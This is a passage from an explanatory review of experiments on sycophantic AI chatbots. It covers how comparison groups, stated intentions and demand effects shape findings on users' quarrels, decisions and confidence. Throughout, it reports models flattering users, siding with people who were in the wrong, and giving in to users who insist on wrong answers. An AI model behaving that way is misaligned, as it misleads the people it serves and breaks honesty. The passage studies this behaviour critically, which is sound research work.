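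Two explanations could reconcile the studies. Affirmation may do little to change people's view of a quarrel, in which case criticism produced most of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured. Or the neutral AI in the study of 1,099 people may have been affirming in effect, as Cheng and colleagues found with their own neutral replies, so that both groups received approval. Participants' ratings of their AI are evidence against the second explanation but don't rule it out, since a person may rate a reply as not especially validating and still feel excused by it. A third group that rated the quarrel without any chat would help show whether the neutral AI made people feel more in the right than no chat did.

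A neutral AI is also not necessarily an accurate one, because some situations warrant a good deal of agreement. For example, a user who refused to lend money to a violent ex-partner was right, and an AI that presents both sides is giving poor advice. Removing all affirmation also removes affirmation the user deserves. An AI that affirmed users only when a panel of impartial readers thought they were right would be a better comparison given the definition of sycophancy, though it would be harder to build.

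### Ordinary models

Most users have default AI products, not ones that researchers have instructed to flatter or criticise them, and the evidence that default products cause harm is weaker. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, GPT without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of people's attitudes, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Iyer takes this to mean that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this setting. That is possible, but a null effect on users is weak evidence about how the model behaved. Its responses may have flattered people but also included content that made their attitudes less extreme.

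*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a sycophantic model with an ordinary one. Participants in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four topics, and then rated the statements again. In one experiment, 1,711 people used GPT-4o. For some, the system prompt told the model to support whatever the user already believed. For others, it told the model to argue for a randomly chosen side. The rest used the model with neither instruction.

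Luettgau and colleagues found that the special prompts made no detectable difference to what people came to believe, with an estimated effect of 0.03 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.12). By comparison, researching a topic at all had an effect of 0.26 in their other experiment. The 0.03 estimate pools the sycophantic and persuasive prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of sycophancy. The topics were also factual, and it may be hard for even a sycophantic model to discuss them without mentioning some true facts.

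The other experiment (1,147 people) used a fourth kind of comparison, which is more realistic than doing nothing. One group researched the topics with ordinary versions of GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral, and the other searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent. If people would otherwise have used a search engine, using a chatbot did not leave them less informed.

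Ordinary models do not always perform well in these comparisons. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* compared an unmodified GPT model with feedback that either confirmed or contradicted people's guesses at a hidden rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite it as evidence that using AI may heighten confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already thinks. People can succeed at such a task only by finding out that they are wrong, so they may be unusually vulnerable to an agreeable assistant.

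### Deciding with and without an AI

Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model, a more sycophantic one and no chat in a single experiment. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The decisions included dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating someone's tax bill, choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and judging a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation.

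For each decision, a participant read the description, answered two comprehension questions, and indicated which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned that decision to one of three conditions. In the control condition, the participant went straight to the final choice. In the other two, they first chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for between two and a half and four minutes. The opening message was prewritten and included the participant's leaning, but they could edit it. The two chat conditions differed by one line in the system prompt, which told the more sycophantic AI to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

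Everyone met all three conditions, so each person served partly as their own control.

The outcome was polarisation, defined as the gap between the average choice of people leaning one way ("up") and the average choice of people leaning the other way ("down"). For the chat conditions, the change in that gap is

change in polarisation = β₁ − β₂

where β₁ is the effect of the chat on people leaning up and β₂ is its effect on people leaning down. If sycophancy drives people further in the direction they already favour, β₁ is positive, β₂ is negative, and the gap widens.

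The ordinary AI had the opposite effect. It lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of people leaning down by 0.103, so polarisation fell by 0.216. The gap without any chat was 1.03, so the AI closed about a fifth of it, even though it gave more arguments for each person's leaning than against it. The estimated effect was a reduction in polarisation in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the only task with a marginally significant increase (p = 0.054), people stated what they would pay for two bags of coffee.

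With the more sycophantic AI, the change was −0.033, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.34). The standard error was 0.036, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.04. This estimate is precise enough to make a sizeable average polarising effect unlikely in these tasks.

The chatbot's measured effect depends on the comparison. The more sycophantic AI kept people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary AI did, so sycophancy influenced decisions. But it made no detectable difference compared with no chat.

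Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the ordinary AI's effect to useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had chatted with it made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had not. The control group also had less time to think, but that probably doesn't explain the effect, which was no larger in tasks where people deliberated for longer and varied with what the AI told them.

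People also became more certain of their choices after using the ordinary AI, in tasks both with and without correct answers. This came with better answers, so it was not necessarily the overconfidence that critics of sycophancy warn about. The more sycophantic AI is more worrying here because it raised certainty more than the ordinary AI did and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant.

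### Whether small decisions say anything about quarrels

An obvious objection is that the tasks, such as making a guess about a tax bill, don't resemble the situations in which people worry about chatbot flattery. In many of the tasks, the stakes were a few dollars at most, and some were hypothetical. The chats lasted about three minutes. Participants had clicked on their leaning only moments earlier, so it was a different kind of view from, for example, a long-held resentment of a brother.

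Conlon and Schwardmann reply that the objection applies both ways, since their tasks represent decisions that social scientists have studied for decades. They also cite their survey of 249 researchers, who read descriptions of the tasks before predicting the results. Of these, 82% expected the ordinary AI to push people further apart, and only 10% expected it to bring them together by as much as it did. Just six predicted that the AI would reduce polarisation and that sycophancy would make the reduction smaller, as happened. The experts should have noticed if the tasks were obviously unsuited to showing harm from sycophancy.

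That is a good answer to the criticism that the researchers picked easy cases, but it is weaker evidence that the result applies to a quarrel. The experts may have assumed that what happens in emotional conversations also happens in calm ones.

The explanation based on information gives a better reason for caution. A chatbot can give many users information they lack about tax, probability and investment. It has only one person's account of a quarrel, so it has less to offer that could offset its flattery. However, the ordinary AI reduced polarisation about as much in tasks that involved a moral choice as in those that didn't, and about as much on questions of preference as on questions of fact. The moral tasks, though, were mostly about small sums and strangers. Conlon and Schwardmann allow that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to a person's identity or ego, and mention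 the work on politics and interpersonal conflict as suggestive of this.

### Change over time without a control group

Researchers who only compare people's answers before and after using a sycophantic AI can attribute a change to sycophancy that a less sycophantic AI would also have produced. In a study by Naveed and Fain, people's confidence in their opinions rose after a discussion by an average of 0.382 points on a five-point scale across all four versions of the AI. The average rise did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.298), although one was instructed to agree with everything and another to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Had the researchers tested only the version instructed to agree, they might have concluded that sycophancy makes people more confident.

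The change within a sycophantic group has several parts:

change = effect of sycophancy + effect of discussing the topic with any AI + effect of everything else

"Everything else" includes spending a few minutes putting one's reasons into words and answering the same question twice. Subtracting the change in a group that used a different AI removes the last two parts if they are the same in both groups. Only a group that used no AI, or used it for something unrelated, as in the conversations about pets, could separate those two parts. Naveed and Fain had no such group, so they could not say whether the AI had raised confidence at all.

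Their second study, with 198 people, has the same gap. Participants drafted emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. Average quality improved by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5 with every version, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions. People often improve an email when they reread it, so some of this improvement might have happened without the AI.

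The lack of a difference in average confidence is only moderately strong evidence, because each version had about 50 users. There may be a difference in how often confidence fell, which was in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first AI but only 3.6% with the ordinary one. However, confidence also fell more often with the most sycophantic version (9.7%) than with the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more agreement means more confidence.

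### Whether people prefer sycophancy

The claim that people like sycophantic AI and want to return to it also depends on the comparison. Participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues were about 13% more likely to say they would use the sycophantic AI again, but the alternative was an AI that had just told them they were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a fairer choice by having 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic version, and those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best.

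The preference for sycophantic AI disappears when the alternative is an ordinary model. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their ordinary and sycophantic versions in how much users respected, trusted or enjoyed them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people rated the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference was only marginally significant.

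People therefore seem to prefer affirmation to criticism or deliberate neutrality, but there's little sign that they want more of it than current products already give them. This weakens the argument that demand will push developers to make AI more and more flattering, though it gives developers no reason to reduce the flattery in their current products.

### Prompted sycophancy and shipped products

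Researchers usually create a sycophantic AI by telling a model to be sycophantic, and the result resembles commercial chatbots more in some studies than in others. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic AI endorsed users about as often as commercial models did, so the study came close to comparing existing products with a critical AI. Its results are therefore more informative about the effects of making chatbots harsher than about the effects of making them more flattering.

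Other prompts make a model much more sycophantic than the products most people have used. On a benchmark of opinions about language technology, Naveed and Fain found that their ordinary model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the most sycophantic. A model that ignored the user's view would score 50%, so even the ordinary model leaned toward agreeing. The versions differed more when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The ordinary model still gave the right answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

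In the broadest check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary AI, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic AI. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the trend was not significant, and at that rate models would need ten years to match the more sycophantic AI.

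This supports the researchers' claim that the ordinary AI was typical, though the evidence has limits. They gave every model the same short system prompt, whereas companies write their own for their products. They also scored only the first reply to a message about an economic task, which may not predict how a model responds later in a conversation or to personal questions, such as those about a marriage.

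Memory of earlier conversations may make products more sycophantic, and laboratory chats usually lack it. Penn State reports that, in research by Calacci and others, models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. An unprompted model in a laboratory may therefore be less sycophantic than the same model on a regular user's phone.

A prompt that changes how much an AI agrees can also change its warmth and tone. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that theirs did not separate these from agreement. Participants gave the accuracy-first AI an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47, although the accuracy-first prompt included an instruction to be respectful. If people discounted the accuracy-first AI's arguments because they found it rude, part of the difference between the groups comes from tone rather than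 agreement.

An AI prompted to be sycophantic in an experiment also takes the user's side every time, while a commercial model does so only some of the time. Suppose a product sides with half of the users who are in the wrong and correctly disagrees with the rest. Its average effect on these users, compared with an AI that always disagreed with them, would be about half of the difference between the experiment's two groups. The average would not show that some users were strongly affected and others not at all.

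Finally, the ordinary model used for comparison changes over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found a complete reversal in behaviour between two tests of the same model access point, two months apart. Two experiments might therefore have used quite different comparisons even if both used an unmodified commercial model with the same name. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a dated version of the model, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and by publishing a sample of its replies so that readers can check what the comparison group was told.

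## Stated intentions and observed behaviour

Even with the right comparison group, an experiment can only show an effect on what it measures. Most sycophancy experiments measure participants' answers to questions minutes after the chat, but the worry about sycophancy is mostly about what users do later, such as whether someone phones the sister they quarrelled with.

### Outcomes ranked by closeness to conduct

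The table below orders seven kinds of outcome by how close they are to actual behaviour, from furthest to closest. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring behaviour than most by asking people, two to three weeks after a chat, whether they had followed the AI's advice.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Ratings | How right people feel about a quarrel, in the studies by Cheng and colleagues |
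| Stated intentions | How likely people say they are to use the AI again, in the same studies |
| Written messages | Letters to the other person in an imagined quarrel, also by Cheng and colleagues |
| Task performance | Finding a hidden rule, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* |
| Paid choices | Dividing real money, in some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks |
| Later self-reports of action | Whether people followed advice, in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues |
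| Records or third-party reports | A phone log, or the sister's own account of whether an apology came |

None of the sycophancy experiments described so far has an outcome from the last row.

The order is rough because closeness to conduct depends both on whether researchers saw the act and on whether it is the act the claim is about. Researchers can watch someone solve a number puzzle, but that is not the behaviour at issue in a claim about personal relationships. A later self-report can be about a real apology, but the researchers have to take the person's word for it.

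Cheng and colleagues' repair questions belong somewhere between the first two rows. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, define intentions as self-instructions or decisions to act. But the three repair statements all begin with "I should", as in "I should apologize for what happened". A person can agree that they should apologise without planning to. The questions therefore measure a sense of duty at least as much as an intention.

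There is even less evidence for "dependence", the other word in that paper's title. Participants only rated how likely they were to use the AI for similar questions in future and how much they trusted it, and the sycophantic group gave higher ratings on both. But people can trust a good dentist and expect to go back without being dependent. The word usually implies that a person finds it hard to stop or has given up other sources of help, and Cheng and colleagues measured neither. A researcher could come closer to measuring behaviour by offering a second, unpaid chat and counting who accepts. One trial, discussed under "One session and repeated use", looked at whether people chose to say goodbye to their AI.

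### How far behaviour follows intention

For about 50 years, psychologists have studied how intentions relate to behaviour, often in research on exercise, diet and other health habits. Conner and Norman put the average correlation between what people intend and what they later do at 0.42, across 465 studies. When researchers took past behaviour into account, the figure fell to 0.22. Someone who already runs every week both intends to run and does run, so much of the raw correlation may reflect habit.

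As Sheeran and Webb point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a correlation also doesn't show how much behaviour would change if something changed the intention. Measuring that takes an experiment. Their meta-analysis *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by d = 0.66 and changed behaviour by a little over half as much, d = 0.36.

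Conner and Norman describe two later reviews of the same kind. In 11 experiments on physical activity, a change of 0.45 in intention went with a change of only 0.15 in behaviour. In 25 experiments on physical activity and healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41.

They give several reasons why people don't act on their intentions. Intentions often don't last, and in one study they correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable but at 0.27 among the others. People are also less likely to act on an intention when the goal is hard to reach or competes with other goals. These reasons apply to apologies too. A participant who has just spent eight turns being told that they behaved badly may feel ready to apologise, but less ready the next day. The sister may not answer the phone, or the participant may decide that keeping the peace with their mother matters more.

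A study of health behaviour suggests that sycophancy could affect behaviour more than the intention ratings imply. In that study, intentions based on anticipated regret, the expectation of feeling bad about not acting, best predicted change. An AI that tells users they have nothing to be sorry for might remove that feeling. Users could then still agree that an apology would be nice but never make one. No sycophancy experiment has tested this.

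### Applying the ratio to apologies

In the live study, sycophancy lowered willingness to repair by a d of about 0.26. If behaviour followed intention as it did in Webb and Sheeran's 47 experiments, the effect on behaviour would be

0.26 × (0.36 / 0.66) ≈ 0.14

The ratios from the two later reviews give 0.09 and 0.17.

If half of the people who talked to the critical AI went on to apologise, and readiness to apologise follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.14 would mean that about 44% of the people who talked to the sycophantic AI apologised. The range from 0.09 to 0.17 corresponds to between four and seven fewer apologies per hundred people. That would add up to a lot of apologies among millions of users, but an experiment could easily miss the difference. Researchers who recorded only whether each person apologised would need about 2,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a fall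 from 50% to 44%, about three times as many as took part in the live study.

The first reason to doubt this estimate is that behaviour can change without any change in intention. Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments whose treatments hardly changed intentions (d = 0.07), and behaviour still changed by 0.20. The treatments presumably had other effects, such as making people more confident that they could succeed. The other set of experiments changed intentions by 0.59 more than these did, and behaviour by 0.16 more. The ratio of these differences is only 0.27, which would reduce the estimated effect on apologies to 0.07.

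The treatments in the meta-analysis strengthened intentions, whereas the concern about sycophancy is that it weakens them, and the ratio may not be the same in both directions. Because the repair questions were about duty, there may be a further gap between what participants endorsed and what they intended.

An apology also differs from exercise in ways that could raise the ratio. It takes a minute and only has to be made once, while most people who intend to exercise have to keep choosing to. On balance, 0.14 is a reasonable guess, but a true effect close to zero or as large as the original 0.26 would not be surprising.

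### The letters

Cheng and colleagues report one outcome that is closer to behaviour than a rating. Participants in the vignette studies wrote messages to the other person in the story, and 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

The letters have some advantages over a seven-point scale, because participants had to use their own words and were not given an apology to agree with. A difference of 25 percentage points is far too large to attribute to chance in groups of this size. It corresponds to a d of about 0.7, which is in line with the effects on the repair ratings in the same studies, so the rating scale itself is unlikely to have produced those effects. Half of the people whom the AI had just defended still apologised or admitted fault.

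The letters are weak evidence about behaviour, though. The analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance, and they could have counted apologies in several ways. The quarrel was also imaginary and nobody sent anything, so participants could apologise to a fictional sister-in-law without giving up any pride or risking a cold reply.

A less obvious problem is that the instructions required a message of at least two sentences "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong". Participants therefore had to give a verdict with reasons, just after reading one from an AI. To follow the instructions, those who accepted the critical reply had to admit fault, and those who accepted the sycophantic reply had to defend themselves. Real messages are often different. People apologise even when they think they were right, because they miss the other person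 or want to avoid further conflict. The letters may therefore be closer to a second measure of how right participants felt than to a prediction of what they would send.

Only the participants in the live study had a real person to write to, but the researchers did not ask them to write a letter, only to give their impressions of the AI.

### What people say they did

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is the best available evidence on whether people act on an AI's advice, although they did not design it to test sycophancy. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 people through Prolific, choosing them to be broadly representative of the UK. Each participant picked a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered 16 questions about it, and then had one 20-minute chat with GPT-4o.

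Eight groups discussed a personal problem with an AI. The versions of the AI differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, whether their instructions called for concrete advice, and whether they could see the participant's personal details and earlier answers. A ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants came back and said whether they had followed the AI's advice.

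In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies. The paper's title is based on the first figure, which would suggest that chatbots have enormous influence over people's lives if it were read without the second.

Some of those reports are probably true. The AI gave advice in the hobby chats too, roughly two pieces in every five exchanges, and it's easy to try a board game that a chatbot has recommended. Other people may have credited the AI with something they would have done anyway, such as going back to the climbing wall. Still others may have misremembered, or said yes because it seemed the helpful answer. Luettgau and colleagues warn about both faulty recall and socially desirable answers.

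The control group shows that the 75.6% establishes little on its own. If all the hobby reports were true, the 75.6% could be true as well. If none were, and people in the advice groups were just as ready to say yes whatever they had done, actually following the advice would explain only about 16 points of it. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the data. The 16 points also don't measure how much the AI changed what people did, because the two groups received different advice. Someone whom the AI told to see a doctor about a bad knee, for example, may already have had an appointment. To measure the AI's effect, researchers would have to ask people who never got the advice whether they had done the same things.

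The question also left it fairly open what counted as following advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, more than 60% of the time, and they treat this as a safety concern. But three weeks is a short time to make a large change, and a person whose AI suggested a new career could have truthfully answered yes after only updating their CV.

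Comparisons among the eight advice groups are more trustworthy, because a general tendency to say yes should affect all of them equally. When the AI had personal information, 77.7% of people reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The four-point difference is small, but random assignment supports it. It may also understate the effect of commercial chatbots that remember months of conversation. However, people might have reported more favourably on an AI that seemed to know them.

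The trial offers some support for using stated intentions to predict behaviour. People who said straight after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to say later that they had. But both answers came from the same person, and people like to appear consistent, so the answers are probably more strongly linked than intention and action are.

The trial provides little evidence about sycophancy. Luettgau and colleagues had another model score the transcripts for sycophancy and found no evidence that the overall score was related to following advice. When they later broke the score into parts, they found that participants reported following advice more when the AI flattered them more or sought their approval more. They had not randomised flattery or approval-seeking, so agreeable people may have drawn more flattery from the AI and also been readier to take its advice.

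The researchers also measured well-being with standard questionnaires. Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Around 6 to 8% of people in every group had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety symptoms, with no sign that personal advice made this more likely. This is mildly reassuring about a single conversation, but the researchers filtered out harmful advice before participants could see it, and most users have no such filter.

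### Finding a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths avoided the problem of self-reports by giving people a puzzle with a right answer. Their experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* adapts a task from 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from an AI.

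Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "goes up by two". An agreeable assistant will then offer 8-10-12. This fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't show which is right, but the participant still feels that they have passed a test.

Batista and Griffiths show that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person who didn't know how the AI chose its examples. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the first sequence and d₁ the sequence that the AI offers in support of the person's guess. If people's guesses follow the probabilities they assign to the rules, then on average

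E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The average probability that people assign to a rule after seeing the AI's example equals the probability they gave it before. If 10% of people would have named the right rule at the start, about 10% will name it after any number of such examples, but each person becomes surer of their first guess.

The researchers tested this with five versions of GPT-5.1.

| Version of the AI | How it chose sequences | Found the rule |
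|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the participant's guess but fit the real rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sequences, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the guess and the real rule | 8.4% |
| Default | No special instruction | 5.9% |

Confidence moved in nearly the opposite direction. It rose by 9.5 points with the confirming AI and 5.4 with the default one, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming AI and 56.8 with the random sequences. Because the task had a right answer, we can tell that the extra confidence was a mistake. More than nine in ten people who used the default AI got the rule wrong, yet their confidence rose on average. In studies of quarrels or politics, which lack such an answer, a rise in confidence might be justified.

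The agreeable AI, which was instructed to make people feel clever, did no worse than the default AI, which had no instructions. A simple account of flattery would not predict this. The results seem to have depended on which examples people saw. Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern with political attitudes.

Some of the differences are also uncertain. Each group had only about 100 people, so the default AI's 5.9% is about six people. The gap between the confirming and disconfirming versions, which is the most direct test of sycophancy, was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The gap between the default and random versions was large (23.6 points), but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

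More people also dropped out of the random group. About 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group, possibly because the random sequences were frustrating. This makes the confidence figures less reliable, but it probably doesn't explain why the groups found the rule at different rates. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, about 24% of the group would still have found the rule.

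The larger limitation is the task, because people have little emotional stake in a puzzle about even numbers. Batista and Griffiths accept that beliefs about politics or relationships might be harder to shift because people hold them more firmly. They also suggest that the effect could be stronger on such topics, since developers train models to avoid giving offence. In the puzzle, the AI was also the participants' only source of evidence. Someone who wrongly believes that their colleagues dislike them can get the same kind of selective support from a chatbot, but they may also see evidence against the belief when they next meet those colleagues.

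## Whether participants guess what the study expects

When a chatbot spends eight turns telling participants that they were right in a quarrel, and the study then asks how right they were, they can probably guess what the researchers are looking for. If they adjust their answers to fit, the study measures their willingness to help the researchers as well as the AI's influence. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called the cues that convey a hypothesis to participants the demand characteristics of an experiment. They include rumours about the study, the recruitment notice, the instructions and the procedure itself.

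### How a guess could change the answers

Orne thought that volunteers want to be a "good subject", someone whose behaviour helps the study work. His evidence that they are cooperative was informal. In one pilot test, participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were told to keep working until the experimenter returned. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, people had to tear up every sheet they finished, and they still kept going for hours. Many assumed it was a test of endurance.

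An experiment by Orne and Scheibe suggests that cues can produce an effect without any treatment. They had people sign release forms, showed them a red panic button and left them for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Ten other people spent four hours in the same room without the button, after being told they were the control group for a sensory deprivation study. The two groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures.

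Sycophancy experiments give participants many cues about what the researchers expect. The AI takes an obvious side, the questions follow immediately, and some of them repeat what the AI has just said. Asking for the same opinion before and after a chat, as Rathje and colleagues and Naveed and Fain did, adds another cue. Orne remarked that "even the dullest college student" knows that the researchers expect a change when a test is given twice with a treatment in between.

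Participants in a vignette study may also answer as they think the person in the story would. After reading that an AI has defended the man in the pregnancy story, for example, they may say they feel more in the right when they don't. Orne recommended a similar exercise as a check on other experiments, in which researchers describe the procedure to people who never go through it and ask them to answer as if they had. If their answers match those of the real participants, demand characteristics could explain the real results too. Vignette participants are partly in the position of this comparison group, although they do read a real reply, which may persuade them.

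A participant might say they owe their sister nothing because the AI persuaded them, or because they think the study expects that answer and want to help. Only persuasion is evidence that sycophancy influences people; a participant who was just being helpful may still intend to ring her. The distinction can be unclear in practice, since Orne thought that people respond to demand characteristics largely without being conscious of it. Agreeing with a chatbot because disagreeing feels rude is different. People presumably do that at home too, so it is part of the effect researchers want to measure.

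*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) points out that random assignment does not remove the problem. Like the errors people make when they imagine a situation, the distortion cancels only if it is the same in both groups. If participants in each group shift their answers towards their own AI's opinion, the distortions run in opposite directions and make the effect look larger. This can happen even with random assignment because the cue comes from the treatment itself.

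### What participants notice

Some features of these experiments make the hypothesis hard to guess. In most of them, each person uses only one AI, so people with the flattering version never see the critical one and may not realise that flattery is the subject. Many also do not recognise the AI's responses as flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

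In Study 2b, sycophancy also had more influence on people who saw the adviser as more objective. That fits persuasion better than demand effects, since people who only want to please the researchers have no obvious reason to care whether the adviser is objective. But participants rated the adviser after reading the reply, so those who already agreed with it may have been more willing to call it objective.

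Participants who don't notice the flattery and think the AI is fair can still think the researchers want to see them agree with it. Even if they don't know about the other group, a rough guess such as "this is about whether AI can change my mind" is enough to widen the difference between the two groups' responses.

Ibrahim and colleagues state that their participants were blind to condition, meaning that nobody told them which version of the AI they had. In a drug trial, a placebo that looks like the drug can keep patients from finding out, although Orne pointed out that they may still notice that they lack the side effects others on the ward have. Researchers can't disguise sycophancy this way, because what the AI says is the treatment. At the end of the three-week trial, participants' ratings of how validating or challenging their AI had been matched the version they had used. The researchers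 had also chosen conversation topics in which the user's behaviour was possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Someone whose AI approved of everything had 12 sessions in which to wonder what the study was about.

The pattern of results in that trial is better evidence against demand effects than the blinding. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one made almost no difference to intellectual humility (d = 0.01) or to how favourably people compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06). Participants who wanted to help the researchers would probably have changed those answers, because it is easy to guess that flattery should make people less humble. The trial did find lower satisfaction with one's social life, but it is much harder to guess that the researchers expected this. The quarrel studies lack this advantage because their main question repeats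 the AI's verdict so closely.

Demand effects are also unlikely to explain the main result of Conlon and Schwardmann. If participants had shared the expectation of most of the surveyed experts and acted on it, they would have moved further the way they already leaned after talking to the ordinary AI, but they moved the other way. People who state a leaning, chat and then decide might assume that the researchers hope for a change of mind, which would produce this result. But the AI also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, which a wish to please the researchers wouldn't explain.

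### Telling participants what to expect

Researchers usually try to hide their hypothesis, but some have measured demand effects by announcing it. de Quidt and colleagues did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Under "weak" demand, some participants read that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to invest, say, more than they normally would, while others read that the researchers expected less. "Strong" demand was a direct request beginning "You will do us a favor if you".

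When researchers only stated what they expected (weak demand), the gap between people pushed towards higher responses and people pushed towards lower ones averaged 0.13 standard deviations, ranging from near zero for an unpaid typing task to 0.29 for returning money to a partner in a trust game. When researchers asked outright for a response (strong demand), the gap averaged 0.6 and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. In a further experiment, people made the same choice before and after a strong request. About 65% moved in the direction requested, 30% did not move and 5% moved the opposite way. So most people will help a researcher who asks outright, but a stated expectation has much less effect.

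Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, ran a similar test on political questions. Across five surveys and more than 12,000 people, they repeated five earlier experiments, including one in which a news article about a white supremacist rally either did or did not stress free speech. They told a random share of participants the hypothesis beforehand, then compared

(effect among people who knew the hypothesis) − (effect among people who did not)

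If participants help researchers to confirm their hypotheses, this difference should be positive, but Mummolo and Peterson found no sign that it was. Even a bonus of $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis had mixed results. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about five in another. It made no difference among people from a different survey company.

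One reason for the null result may be that participants weren't paying attention. Without any hint, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, and many still got it wrong when the instructions stated it. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, relays this explanation from a researcher named Sood. If it is right, the result may not carry over to live chats about participants' own quarrels, because people can skim a line of instructions but are unlikely to miss which side the AI takes over eight turns.

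More recent tests are closer to the sycophancy experiments. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis and told others nothing. They recruited through Prolific, as many of the sycophancy studies did, and one of their three tasks was a vignette about a moral dilemma. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the study was about, but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. This is the best evidence that the results of Studies 2a and 2b are not due to participants wanting to please the researchers. But a researcher's statement of a hypothesis is a different cue from an AI's verdict on the character the participant is playing.

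*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested how much an ill-intentioned researcher could distort a study's results. The researchers gave the two groups in each comparison strong cues about the desired result, pushing them in opposite directions. The same could happen in a sycophancy study when one AI says "you were right" and the other says "you were wrong". The cues never eliminated or reversed a real difference, but in the larger online samples they could create a difference where none existed. A small effect in a large sample, such as the one on willingness to repair, therefore deserves more suspicion than a large effect.

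De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this work in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact of demand effects looks limited and that good design normally controls them. But none of the tests described here involved a conversation with an AI, and none of the sycophancy experiments described so far varied what participants knew about the hypothesis. The best available estimate of demand effects in sycophancy experiments therefore comes from other tasks.

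### A bound for the live study

In Study 3 by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy lowered willingness to repair by 0.49 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.75. Half the width of that interval is 0.265, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.135. With 400 people in each group,

standard deviation ≈ 0.135 / √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 1.9

d ≈ 0.49 / 1.9 ≈ 0.26

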